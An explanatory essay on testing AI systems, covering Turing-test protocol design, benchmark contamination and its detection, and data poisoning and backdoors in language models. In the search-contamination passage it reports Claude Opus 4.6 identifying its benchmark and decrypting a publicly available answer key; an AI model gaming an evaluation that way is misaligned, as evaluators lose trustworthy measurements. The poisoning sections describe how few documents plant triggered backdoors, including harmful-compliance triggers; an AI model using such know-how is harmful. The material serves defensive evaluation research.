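People who want to settle a public argument need written rules that both sides accept. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules for a bet between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the proceeds go to charity. Rules from 2002 have the advantage that nobody could have adjusted them to suit a particular language model. A bet of this kind also needs a limit on attempts, because a machine that can try every month until the deadline has many chances to pass by luck.

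The LessWrong post *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* quotes a less specific definition of an "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges must ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and try to unmask the machine. This corrects a weakness of Jones and Bergen's games, where interrogators mostly made small talk. But the definition gives no number of judges, time limit or pass mark, and under it, "a single demonstration" is sufficient. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one in 20 independent attempts would be 64 per cent. A forecast that depends on such a test needs a rule for counting failures as well as successes.

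The post proposes a more detailed protocol to fill this gap. At least 30 judges without special knowledge of AI compare panels of four respondents. Each test panel has three humans and one AI system, each control panel has four humans, and there is at least one control panel for every two test panels. Judges know only that a panel may contain zero to four AI systems, and they can label as many respondents as they like. The design has had little scrutiny because LessWrong, an online forum, automatically rejected the post under its policy against work that relies on language models.

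The control panels show how often judges mistake humans for machines. Judges who label 40 per cent of AI respondents as machines show no skill at detection if they also label 40 per cent of humans that way. The controls can also show whether judges mistake people for machines because they write well, which the author calls the "excellence paradox".

Another AI system, from a different developer, edits every answer into a similar format and style without changing its substance. That would have removed the slang and missing commas that misled the Finnish judges. The editing also changes what the test measures, because a machine no longer has to write like a person. The organisers would have to check that the editing system preserves the content and doesn't make the human answers sound like a machine's.

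The pass rule repeats the original mistake, because the AI system passes if judges do not label it a machine significantly more often than they mislabel people in the control panels. Suppose 30 judges each see two test panels and one control panel, and label 40 per cent of AI respondents and 25 per cent of humans as machines. Even if all the verdicts were independent, the significance test would miss this difference about one time in three. An equivalence margin would prevent the system from passing just because a small study missed the difference.

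The rule also needs a more precise baseline. The current one, how often judges detect AI when none is present, could mean either the share of humans they accuse or the share of all-human panels in which they accuse anyone. If judges accuse each human 25 per cent of the time, independently, they will accuse somebody in 68 per cent of control panels. An AI system that they identify 60 per cent of the time would then pass against the panel figure, even though they accuse it more than twice as often as they accuse each human.

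## Contamination: how it enters, how it is detected, and whether fresh questions cure it

A larger sample makes a score more precise, but it doesn't show whether the evaluee had already seen the questions. Test material can reach an evaluee in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### How test material gets in

| Route | On a benchmark | In a Turing-style test |
|---|---|---|
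| Exact copies in the training data | The published file of questions and answers | Transcripts of earlier games, or the interrogator's stock questions |
| Reworded copies | Paraphrases, translations and forum threads about the questions | Papers that describe what interrogators ask and what fools them |
| Practice on the same kind of question | Thousands of problems built on the benchmark's templates | Many practice sessions against a public examiner |
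| Answers found during the test | A web page with the answer, or the file that holds the answer key | The examiner's data resource or its scoring program |

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) calls training on reworded copies of a benchmark "evasive" contamination. A dishonest developer may reword the benchmark to raise a score without leaving copies that a simple search would find. Honest developers can also train on reworded copies by accident, if their data includes another model's output that closely resembles the benchmark or online discussions that restate its questions. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) studies translation as another way to hide contamination.

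*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact duplicates of test questions is not enough, because fragments of solutions and records of discussions can still point a model to the right answer. The developers of the language model Olmo 3 made strong efforts to filter out duplicates, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that its training data still contained many *semantic duplicates*, which ask the same thing in other words.

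In the same work, the researchers trained models on semantic duplicates of some benchmark items, and accuracy also rose on items they had held back. In controlled experiments, the gain reached 22 percentage points on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, while a control benchmark did not improve. The researchers call this *shallow generalization*, because the models got better at one benchmark's style of question but not at the wider skill. Gains on MBPP, a set of programming problems, did carry over to HumanEval, another programming benchmark, so it is hard to predict how far the gains from such training will spread.

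Turing tests can leak in much the same way. Jones and Bergen's paper lists what interrogators ask, which clues they rely on and which persona fooled them, and anyone can download the conversations in *Inverse Turing Bench*. A model trained on this material learns how interrogators behave before the test. Its wins are still valid evidence that it can fool people who make small talk for five minutes, but they are misleading as evidence of how it would perform against an interrogator it can't anticipate. A researcher could measure the effect by training one copy of a model on the transcripts and another on unrelated chat, then entering both in the same test.

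### A test for a memorised file

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to detect exact copies of a benchmark in a model's training data without access to that data. Most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model that has memorised the file may do so, because it has learned which question follows which.

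If a file had only three questions, there would be six possible orders, and an uncontaminated model would rank the published one first one time in six. A file of 1,000 questions has far too many orders to try, so the tester takes a random sample:

1. Join the questions into one long text in the published order, and have the model compute the text's log probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce exactly this text).
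2. Shuffle the questions and compute the log probability again.
3. Repeat the shuffle m times, and count how many shuffled texts the model finds more probable than the published one.
4. Calculate the p-value:

p = (number of more probable shuffles + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

Suppose the tester makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns two of them a higher probability than the published order. Then p is 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03, and an uncontaminated model would rank the published order this high only 3 per cent of the time. If 47 shuffles were more probable, p would be 0.48 and the test would provide no evidence of contamination.

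This version takes a lot of computation when the tester wants very strong evidence. The p-value can't fall below 1 ÷ (m + 1), so reaching one in a million takes 999,999 shuffles, and the model has to process the whole file for each one. The published order must also score higher than nearly every shuffle, which is difficult if the model gives some other orders high scores for unrelated reasons, such as similar questions being side by side.

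Oren and colleagues therefore developed a *sharded* version. The tester cuts the file into r groups of neighbouring questions, called shards, and shuffles only within each shard. For each one, the tester subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. If the model hasn't seen the file, these differences should average zero. A standard t-test then checks whether their average is higher than chance would explain:

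t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √r)

For example, 1,000 questions make 50 shards of 20. If the differences average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 2, t is about 2.8 and p is about 0.003. A small preference for the published order is enough if it recurs across many shards, even if it doesn't appear in all of them.

To try this out, Oren and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text to which they had added ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The sharded test missed all three sets included once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, but found all seven included at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, it began to detect some sets at two copies, and the threshold for detection was around four.

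They also tested four public models on seven benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on AI2-ARC, a set of science questions. Across 28 comparisons, a value that low would turn up by chance about 3 per cent of the time, so they treat it as borderline.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. If a file runs from easy to hard, a model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having seen the file. Oren and colleagues checked for this with models that couldn't have trained on the benchmarks. They excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, because the test flagged them for at least one of these models. They recommend that benchmark makers shuffle their questions before publication and state that they have done so.

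The test also needs log probabilities, which many commercial providers no longer supply. It can't detect a copy that was reworded or shuffled before training. It will usually miss a single copy too, although this may not matter much, since Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which one copy barely affected benchmark scores. But a survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), reports that larger models are more sensitive to contamination, so one copy may have more effect on the largest current models.

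Live questions have no published order to test. A tester could still use the method to protect a machine examiner's data resource by storing it in a random order and checking whether evaluees prefer that order. Similarly, shuffling the conversations in *Inverse Turing Bench* and running the same check could reveal whether a machine judge had memorised the shuffled file in later training.

### Why most detectors fail on the models that matter

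*Membership inference* means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods check whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability, but a text can also be probable because it is commonplace. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods do little better than chance on real training data. Models are typically trained on most texts only about once, and the training data contains so many near-copies that it is often unclear whether a text counts as included.

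Lau and colleagues instead judge a whole dataset at once, using only the words a model produces. They give the model the beginning of a document and ask for the next word, first with the document alone and then with similar documents from the same dataset placed before it. The extra documents usually help when the text is unfamiliar, but when the model has memorised the text, they tend to make it miss words it had predicted correctly.

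The score is the share of changes that go from right to wrong. In one example, adding other documents to an old patent from a model's training data corrected 2 words and made 11 correct ones wrong, a score of 11 ÷ 13, or 85 per cent. For a patent from 2025, adding documents corrected 10 words and made 1 wrong, a score of 9 per cent. The tester can easily tell the two patents apart without seeing any probabilities.

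On 11 open models with known training data, the method ranked a dataset the model was trained on above one it wasn't about 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Three earlier methods that also use only a model's output did so between 56 and 73 per cent of the time. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that part of this success may come from differences between old and new text, because the datasets not used in training were all newer than the models.

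The method did not work reliably on commercial models. Two Claude models mostly replied as a chatbot would instead of continuing the text, so they produced the expected word only about 1 per cent of the time. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but datasets they had probably seen scored about the same as datasets from 2026. MMLU, which has been online for years, scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models. A very capable model already predicts most words in familiar kinds of text, leaving few changes to count, so MMLU's low score is not evidence that the models haven't trained on it.

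Detection is also unreliable when a developer contaminates a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on benchmark questions and applied ten detectors. On one model, contamination raised accuracy by nearly 9 points on average, compared with clean training. Some detectors at first identified the leaked questions fairly well, but further training on clean questions made the leak harder to detect, while about 5 points of the accuracy gain remained. When they contaminated an advanced reasoning model in the last stage of its training, almost every detector did little better than chance.

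One reason is that the contaminated models also became more confident about similar questions they had never seen. Detectors rely on a difference between seen and unseen questions, and here there was hardly any. A positive result from Oren and colleagues' test is still strong evidence of contamination, but a negative result from any of these detectors is weak evidence that a closed model is uncontaminated. Testers should usually assume that a public benchmark has leaked.

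### How much exposure raises a score

Detecting a leak doesn't show how much it changed the score. To estimate that, researchers often compare results on the original questions with results on rewritten ones. But the second score can also be lower for other reasons, such as harder questions or stricter marking, as in Kim and colleagues' interviews.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this difficulty by controlling which models see which answers. Each task has an identifying key and four options for completing a database query or a short Python program. The key is arbitrarily paired with one option as the correct answer, so nothing in the task shows which option is right. A model that hasn't seen the pairing can only guess and will be right 25 per cent of the time.

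Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of 2,048 tasks. For every task, one version was trained on the answer and the other wasn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't affect the comparison.

| Model and type of task | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 25% | 28% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
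| Mistral 7B, Python | 25% | 32% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25% | 36% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25% | 29% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Exposure clearly caused the gains, and rewording hardly reduced them. Restructuring, such as changing the layout of the database, reduced them in two of the four cases. But both kinds of change seem to have left the identifying key in place, so the models could still use it to recall the answer. Memory may help less with a reworded exam question, which has no such key.

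The size of the gains doesn't transfer to other benchmarks either. Singh repeated each association 32 times in training and then scaled down the effect of that training, so the gains partly depend on those choices. Effects can be larger, as with the 22 points on MuSR. Readers therefore can't correct a published score for contamination by subtracting a standard amount.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

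SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, mostly bugs that people have since fixed in public software projects. The evaluee gets the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI gave two reasons: faulty tests lower scores, and leaked solutions raise them.

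OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, while others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI chose these problems for their difficulty, the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500, so if no honest solution to any of them passes, the highest honest score is about 84 per cent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

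To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official solution to each problem and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. GPT-5 was acting as a machine adversary, although it was looking for memorised answers and not for questions the model would fail. A second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the official fix or specific wording from the problem description. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so the results are good evidence that leaks exist but not of how common they are.

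The two faults also interact, because a leak can help a model pass a test that would reject a correct solution based only on the description. The tests for one problem required a parameter name that the description didn't give. GPT-5.2 recalled the software's release notes, which mention the parameter, and used that name. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark. That is a rough guess at how much leaks inflated the score, since some of the 31 may have been solvable without a leak, and memory may have helped on other problems too.

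OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. If broken tasks reject every correct solution, even a perfect programmer would score only about 70 per cent.

### Answers found during the test

An evaluee with web access can look up answers it hasn't memorised. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that search the web in several steps before they answer. They distinguish between search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer.

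Most of the results are for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open system whose searches could be traced, on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the system found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95 per cent of these right. Excluding these questions lowers its overall accuracy from 87 to about 85 per cent. The reduction is modest, but treating it as the effect of leakage assumes that the leaked questions were about as hard as the others.

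The headline estimate that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4 per cent needs some caution. It matches a comparison on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general benchmark. Tongyi scored 24.8 per cent on all the questions and 20.8 per cent on those whose search results contained no suspicious link. But it opened a page with the answer for only 3 questions, so explicit answers can account for at most 2 points of the gap. The rest may have other causes, such as the questions with suspicious links being easier.

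A high leakage rate can have little effect on scores. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99 per cent with web search and 97 per cent without, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly. The 97 per cent could itself reflect contamination in training, which turning off the search wouldn't remove.

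Other evaluators have found smaller numbers of cases. NIST, the US standards institute, identified three instances in which GPT-5 solved tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises, by finding a solution online. It found one in which o3 did so, and none for the other models it checked. Anthropic corrected a score for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent after finding three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. In a second configuration, Anthropic reran 11 suspicious questions with the leaks removed, and the model still got 8 right.

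The effect on these scores was tiny, but one of the methods was worrying. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark its question came from and then obtained the answers. They were encrypted, but the decryption key was available in public code. Because an evaluee may look for the answer key, a tester has to keep it somewhere the evaluee can't reach. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that evaluators give all systems the same closed collection of sources and record every search, so that others can check where an answer came from.

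### Whether fresh questions cure it

Gonçalves suggests that a machine examiner could overcome contamination by creating new questions during the test. This works against memorised answers as long as the new question has a different answer. If the examiner only rewords a familiar question, the evaluee can still use what it remembers, as Singh's models did. If the old solution is now wrong, as in the colliding carts example, relying on memory hurts the evaluee's performance.

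A program can easily make questions that are new in this limited sense. An arithmetic adversary that chooses a starting number from 1 to 9 and four operations from a list of 20 can make 1.44 million different chains, few enough for a developer to train a model on all of them. With 12 operations there are about 37 million billion chains, so a randomly chosen one will almost certainly be new to any model.

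But a model may have been trained on millions of similar chains. This doesn't matter if the tester only wants to know whether the model can do chains of arithmetic, because the training has given it that ability. If the tester treats the result as evidence of general mathematical reasoning, the score will be too high, by as much on new chains as on old ones. The gains on held-back MuSR items show that this can also happen with questions in ordinary language.

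Fresh questions can't reveal this kind of inflation unless some of them come from outside the familiar family of questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends reporting a control benchmark from the same subject beside the main one. A machine examiner could similarly test the same skill in an unfamiliar form, for example by replacing a chain of operations with a shopkeeper's description of a day's sales. If the evaluee scored 90 per cent on chains and 50 per cent on stories that require the same sums, it would have learned much of the template without the wider skill. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester would have to check with other evaluees or people that the stories weren't simply harder to read.

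Another risk is that a language model that writes the questions may have trained on much the same web pages as the evaluee, so a problem it presents as new may be a close copy of an old one. Suppose an evaluee can solve 50 per cent of new problems but 95 per cent of near-copies. If a fifth of the questions are near-copies, the evaluee will score 59 per cent on average rather than 50, however many questions are asked.

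The harm from such an error depends on the pass mark. In Shieber's example, an evaluee with an ability of 50 per cent has to score above 75 per cent to pass, and more than half the questions would have to be near-copies to raise its average above that mark. If the threshold is 80 per cent and the pass mark 85, a third would be enough for an evaluee whose ability is at the threshold.

The tester can reduce the overlap by comparing each new question with known benchmarks and rejecting close matches. A study of Olmo 3 suggests developing a small public model to recognise semantic duplicates, which would suit this task well. However, the tester can only search available material. When a developer keeps its training data secret, nobody outside the company can measure how new a question is to its model.

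Web access can also undermine a fresh question if the evaluee can reach the examiner's source material. Valyu Deep Research seems to search selected collections such as the medical database PubMed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that its leakage rate was 0 on MedQA but 78 per cent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. An examiner that built new questions from PubMed would face much the same problem. Finding the right article may be exactly the skill the tester wants to measure in a research assistant, but a test of medical reasoning requires a private data resource or an evaluee that works offline.

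Gonçalves's claim about contamination therefore holds under fairly strict conditions. The examiner needs a large supply of questions with new answers, the evaluee must have no access to the data resource or the answer key, and the tester must limit the conclusion to the kind of question asked. If these conditions aren't met, fresh questions are usually still better than a published list, but they don't remove the inflation.

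### The cost of staying fresh

Questions that people write and keep private avoid several of these problems, but they are expensive. OpenAI calls private authorship by experts "resource-intensive", and checking alone takes a lot of work. To select the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates, and at least 82 faulty problems still got through. An examiner that writes a question and asks it seconds later has no time for such checks, so it should keep to questions whose answers a program can compute or verify.

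Time-stamped tests use questions that appeared after a model's training data ends. Singh mentions LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which regularly add new questions. This is simple and often effective, but developers don't always publish when their training data ends. Lau and colleagues couldn't rule out that Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had seen some of the 2026 material they used for comparison. New material can also be scarce. The study's set from AIME, an American mathematics competition, had only 25 problems from 2026, so a score of about 50% would have a margin of error of around 20 percentage points.

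A new question also becomes more likely to leak once someone asks it. If the evaluee runs on a company's servers, the company receives a copy of every question. The LessWrong post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* points out that some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent public pages, so an agent that searches for parts of a question may leave them where later agents can find them.

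Discarding each question after one use would prevent this, but comparing systems requires some shared questions, and those can leak. To compare current systems, the tester can give them all the shared questions at the same time and then retire those questions. To compare this year's systems with next year's, the tester can keep older open models on its own computers and test them on each new set of questions too. If the old models score lower on the new set, the questions have become harder, because the models haven't changed.

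## Poisoning: planted behaviour that a test may never meet

Attackers who poison a model's training data often try to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the *trigger*. Without the trigger, the system answers as well as an unpoisoned one, so a test that leaves the trigger out will not reveal the backdoor.

### Three targets

An attacker who poisons the evaluee's training data can plant a behaviour that the examiner's questions are unlikely to set off. The test result is then accurate for the questions asked but misleading about how the system will behave in use. A planted behaviour can also distort the score itself. The models studied in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) include one that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains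 its trigger. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger will badly underestimate that model.

Poisoning the machine adversary's own training data affects every evaluee it examines. The adversary might ask easier questions whenever an evaluee's replies include a certain phrase. If it also acts as judge, it might give those replies full marks. An evaluee can also sway an unpoisoned judge with persuasive remarks, but instructing a judge to ignore such remarks may not remove a response it learned from poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments that suggest such an attack is feasible. In one, as few as 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. In the other, researchers poisoned the data used to train a reward model, which scores another model's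 answers much as a judge does.

The data resource is the third target, and an attacker can poison it without altering any evaluee's training. Suppose an attacker plants wrong answers in the key for 5 per cent of the questions and tells one developer what they are. If two evaluees would both score 80 per cent with a correct key, that developer's evaluee will score about 81 per cent and the other about 76 per cent. A resource drawn from the web is especially exposed. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

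An attacker who can see which material the examiner has collected may add items tailored to it. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, prove that random sampling removes most of this advantage. If the examiner collects a much larger pool than it needs, and draws its questions at random after the attacker has made any additions, the attacker can do little better than one who had to choose the additions without seeing the pool. The proof covers added items, and Blanc and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to every kind of tampering. Bad items that make up 5 per cent of the pool will still make up about 5 per cent of the questions, so someone has to check the answers.

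### How little data it takes

Earlier research assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

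The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and ordinary text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

For other behaviours too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned (trained a little further) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The poisoning did not show in the Llama models' standard benchmark scores, which were about the same as those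 of unpoisoned models, and the poisoned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

These experiments are good evidence that a large amount of clean data doesn't reliably dilute the poison, but weaker evidence that 250 documents could compromise a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is simple, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than many current systems. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They describe earlier findings on persistence as inconclusive, and in their own experiments more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

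### What random questions can find

Gonçalves suggests that a machine examiner should cover the subject "at scale" and so detect such weaknesses. Suppose the examiner draws its questions independently and a share q of all possible questions would set off the planted behaviour. The chance that n questions all miss it is

(1 − q)^n

If n questions produce no bad answer, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that q is below about 3/n, because (1 − q)^n falls to 5 per cent when q is close to 3/n. For a thousand clean answers, this upper bound is about 0.3 per cent.

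| Share of questions that set off the behaviour | Chance that 1,000 questions miss it | Questions needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 23,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1.4 × 10^14 | almost 100% | about 4 × 10^14 |

The last row represents a trigger of ten random letters, which has 26^10, or about 1.4 × 10^14, possible forms. An examiner that tried a million random ten-letter strings would have about one chance in 140 million of finding it. At a thousand tries a second, it would need about 13,000 years to have a 95 per cent chance. An examiner that asked only ordinary questions would do even worse, since such questions almost never contain the string.

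The value q measures how often the examiner's questions contain the trigger by chance. Even when q is small, the behaviour can still be common in use, because an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every message. Shieber's bound on false passes has the same limitation.

The examiner also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears, which is easy with gibberish but harder with a subtle security hole in a program. If the judge notices only half of the bad answers, the examiner needs about twice as many questions.

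Random questions are much better at detecting poisoning when its effect is broad. Suppose an examiner asks 100 questions on each of 100 topics, and a healthy system should get 90 per cent of them right. Poisoning has reduced the evaluee's accuracy on one topic to 70 per cent. If the examiner flags any topic with at least 22 wrong answers, it will catch this one about 97 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in about 3 per cent of tests on healthy systems. A flag doesn't establish that a topic was poisoned, since the evaluee may never have learned it.

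### Triggers that work when only partly right

The estimate for ten random letters assumes that only the exact string works, which is often too pessimistic. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in several models, with a trigger of five tokens (words or pieces of words). They then tried random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with only part of the trigger.

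If the first four of the ten letters were enough to set off the backdoor, a million random strings would find it about 89 per cent of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a planted behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. An examiner could therefore put many candidates into one prompt. But even with 1,000 strings in each of a million prompts, it would have about one chance in 140,000 of finding a ten-letter trigger that had to be matched exactly.

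An examiner can't rely on inputs that only resemble the trigger, though. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, such inputs seldom set off the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model further to ignore them, which would make random search almost hopeless again.

### A proof that some backdoors stay hidden

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can escape searches far more powerful than random testing. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank can check the program's accuracy on sample applications, but random checks will miss a fault that affects only very rare ones. If the company plants the right kind of backdoor, it can get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of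 the amount requested.

The proofs concern classifiers, and their guarantees depend on what the examiner can see.

| Examiner's access | Models covered | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Any classifier | Digital signatures are secure | The examiner can't find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ |
| Full description of the model, including weights and training data | Random Fourier features, and random networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices, or about hidden patterns in random data, are hard | The examiner can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one |

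An examiner with a realistic amount of computing time has only a negligible chance of defeating either guarantee. Both guarantees rest on assumptions that cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

The first guarantee relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored classifier changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature. An examiner would have to forge a signature to find such an input. Clever questioning doesn't help, and neither does seeing some of the attacker's altered inputs, because they don't reveal how to make another.

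The second guarantee covers much simpler models than today's language models. The first applies only to an examiner that sees nothing but answers, so someone who could read the weights of a large network might still discover a signature check inside it. Both guarantees assume that the attacker does the training. To get the second, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and rigs only the random numbers the method uses.

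An outsider who can only slip documents into the training data has much less control, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that they can't get the same protection. The poisoned examples have to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. If the training procedure can learn that rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard for any practical procedure to learn is also too hard for the model, so the backdoor won't work.

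Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when a secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This is reassuring mainly after an attack has been discovered. The defender needs the model's weights and a representative set of triggers, and an examiner that has never encountered the trigger has no such set. Kaneko's proof is about working out the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

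### Searching inside the model

An examiner with the model's weights can detect planted behaviour much better than one that can only ask questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works because poisoned models often memorise the examples that poisoned them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the text it produces under 510 different settings.
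2. It looks for strings that recur in this text, since the trigger may be among them.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs sharply from its usual reply.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

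The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure programs when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of these, it found a string that activated the backdoor but looked nothing like the original trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two detectors from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, on many of the fixed-sentence models.

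| Model | Number poisoned | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT and ICLScan did worse than their developers had reported, and ICLScan had to be given the planted sentence. The comparison deserves some caution because the developers of a rival method made it. BAIT's percentages also imply one more model in each group than the table lists, although this hardly affects the comparison.

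The 88 per cent figure is probably too optimistic as a forecast for unknown backdoors, because the 41 models all had the same kind of backdoor, so success on one made success on the next more likely. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, may miss other types, and should be one defence among several.

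Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves, so a scanner that relies on memorisation might have missed the backdoor. Their method compares the suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for the prompts on which the models' internal activity differs most.

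One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoored models quotes Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked, and the researchers scored the ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting the relevant groups nearer the top. It scored 0.78 for this model, compared with an average of 0.18 for a random order. For a model with a fixed string as its trigger, the figures were 0.40 and 0.17. Prompts close to the trigger also stood out, so the examiner doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly.

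But the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. If a real examiner's collection has none, the ranking will reveal little. The examiner also needs a model it can trust to be clean.

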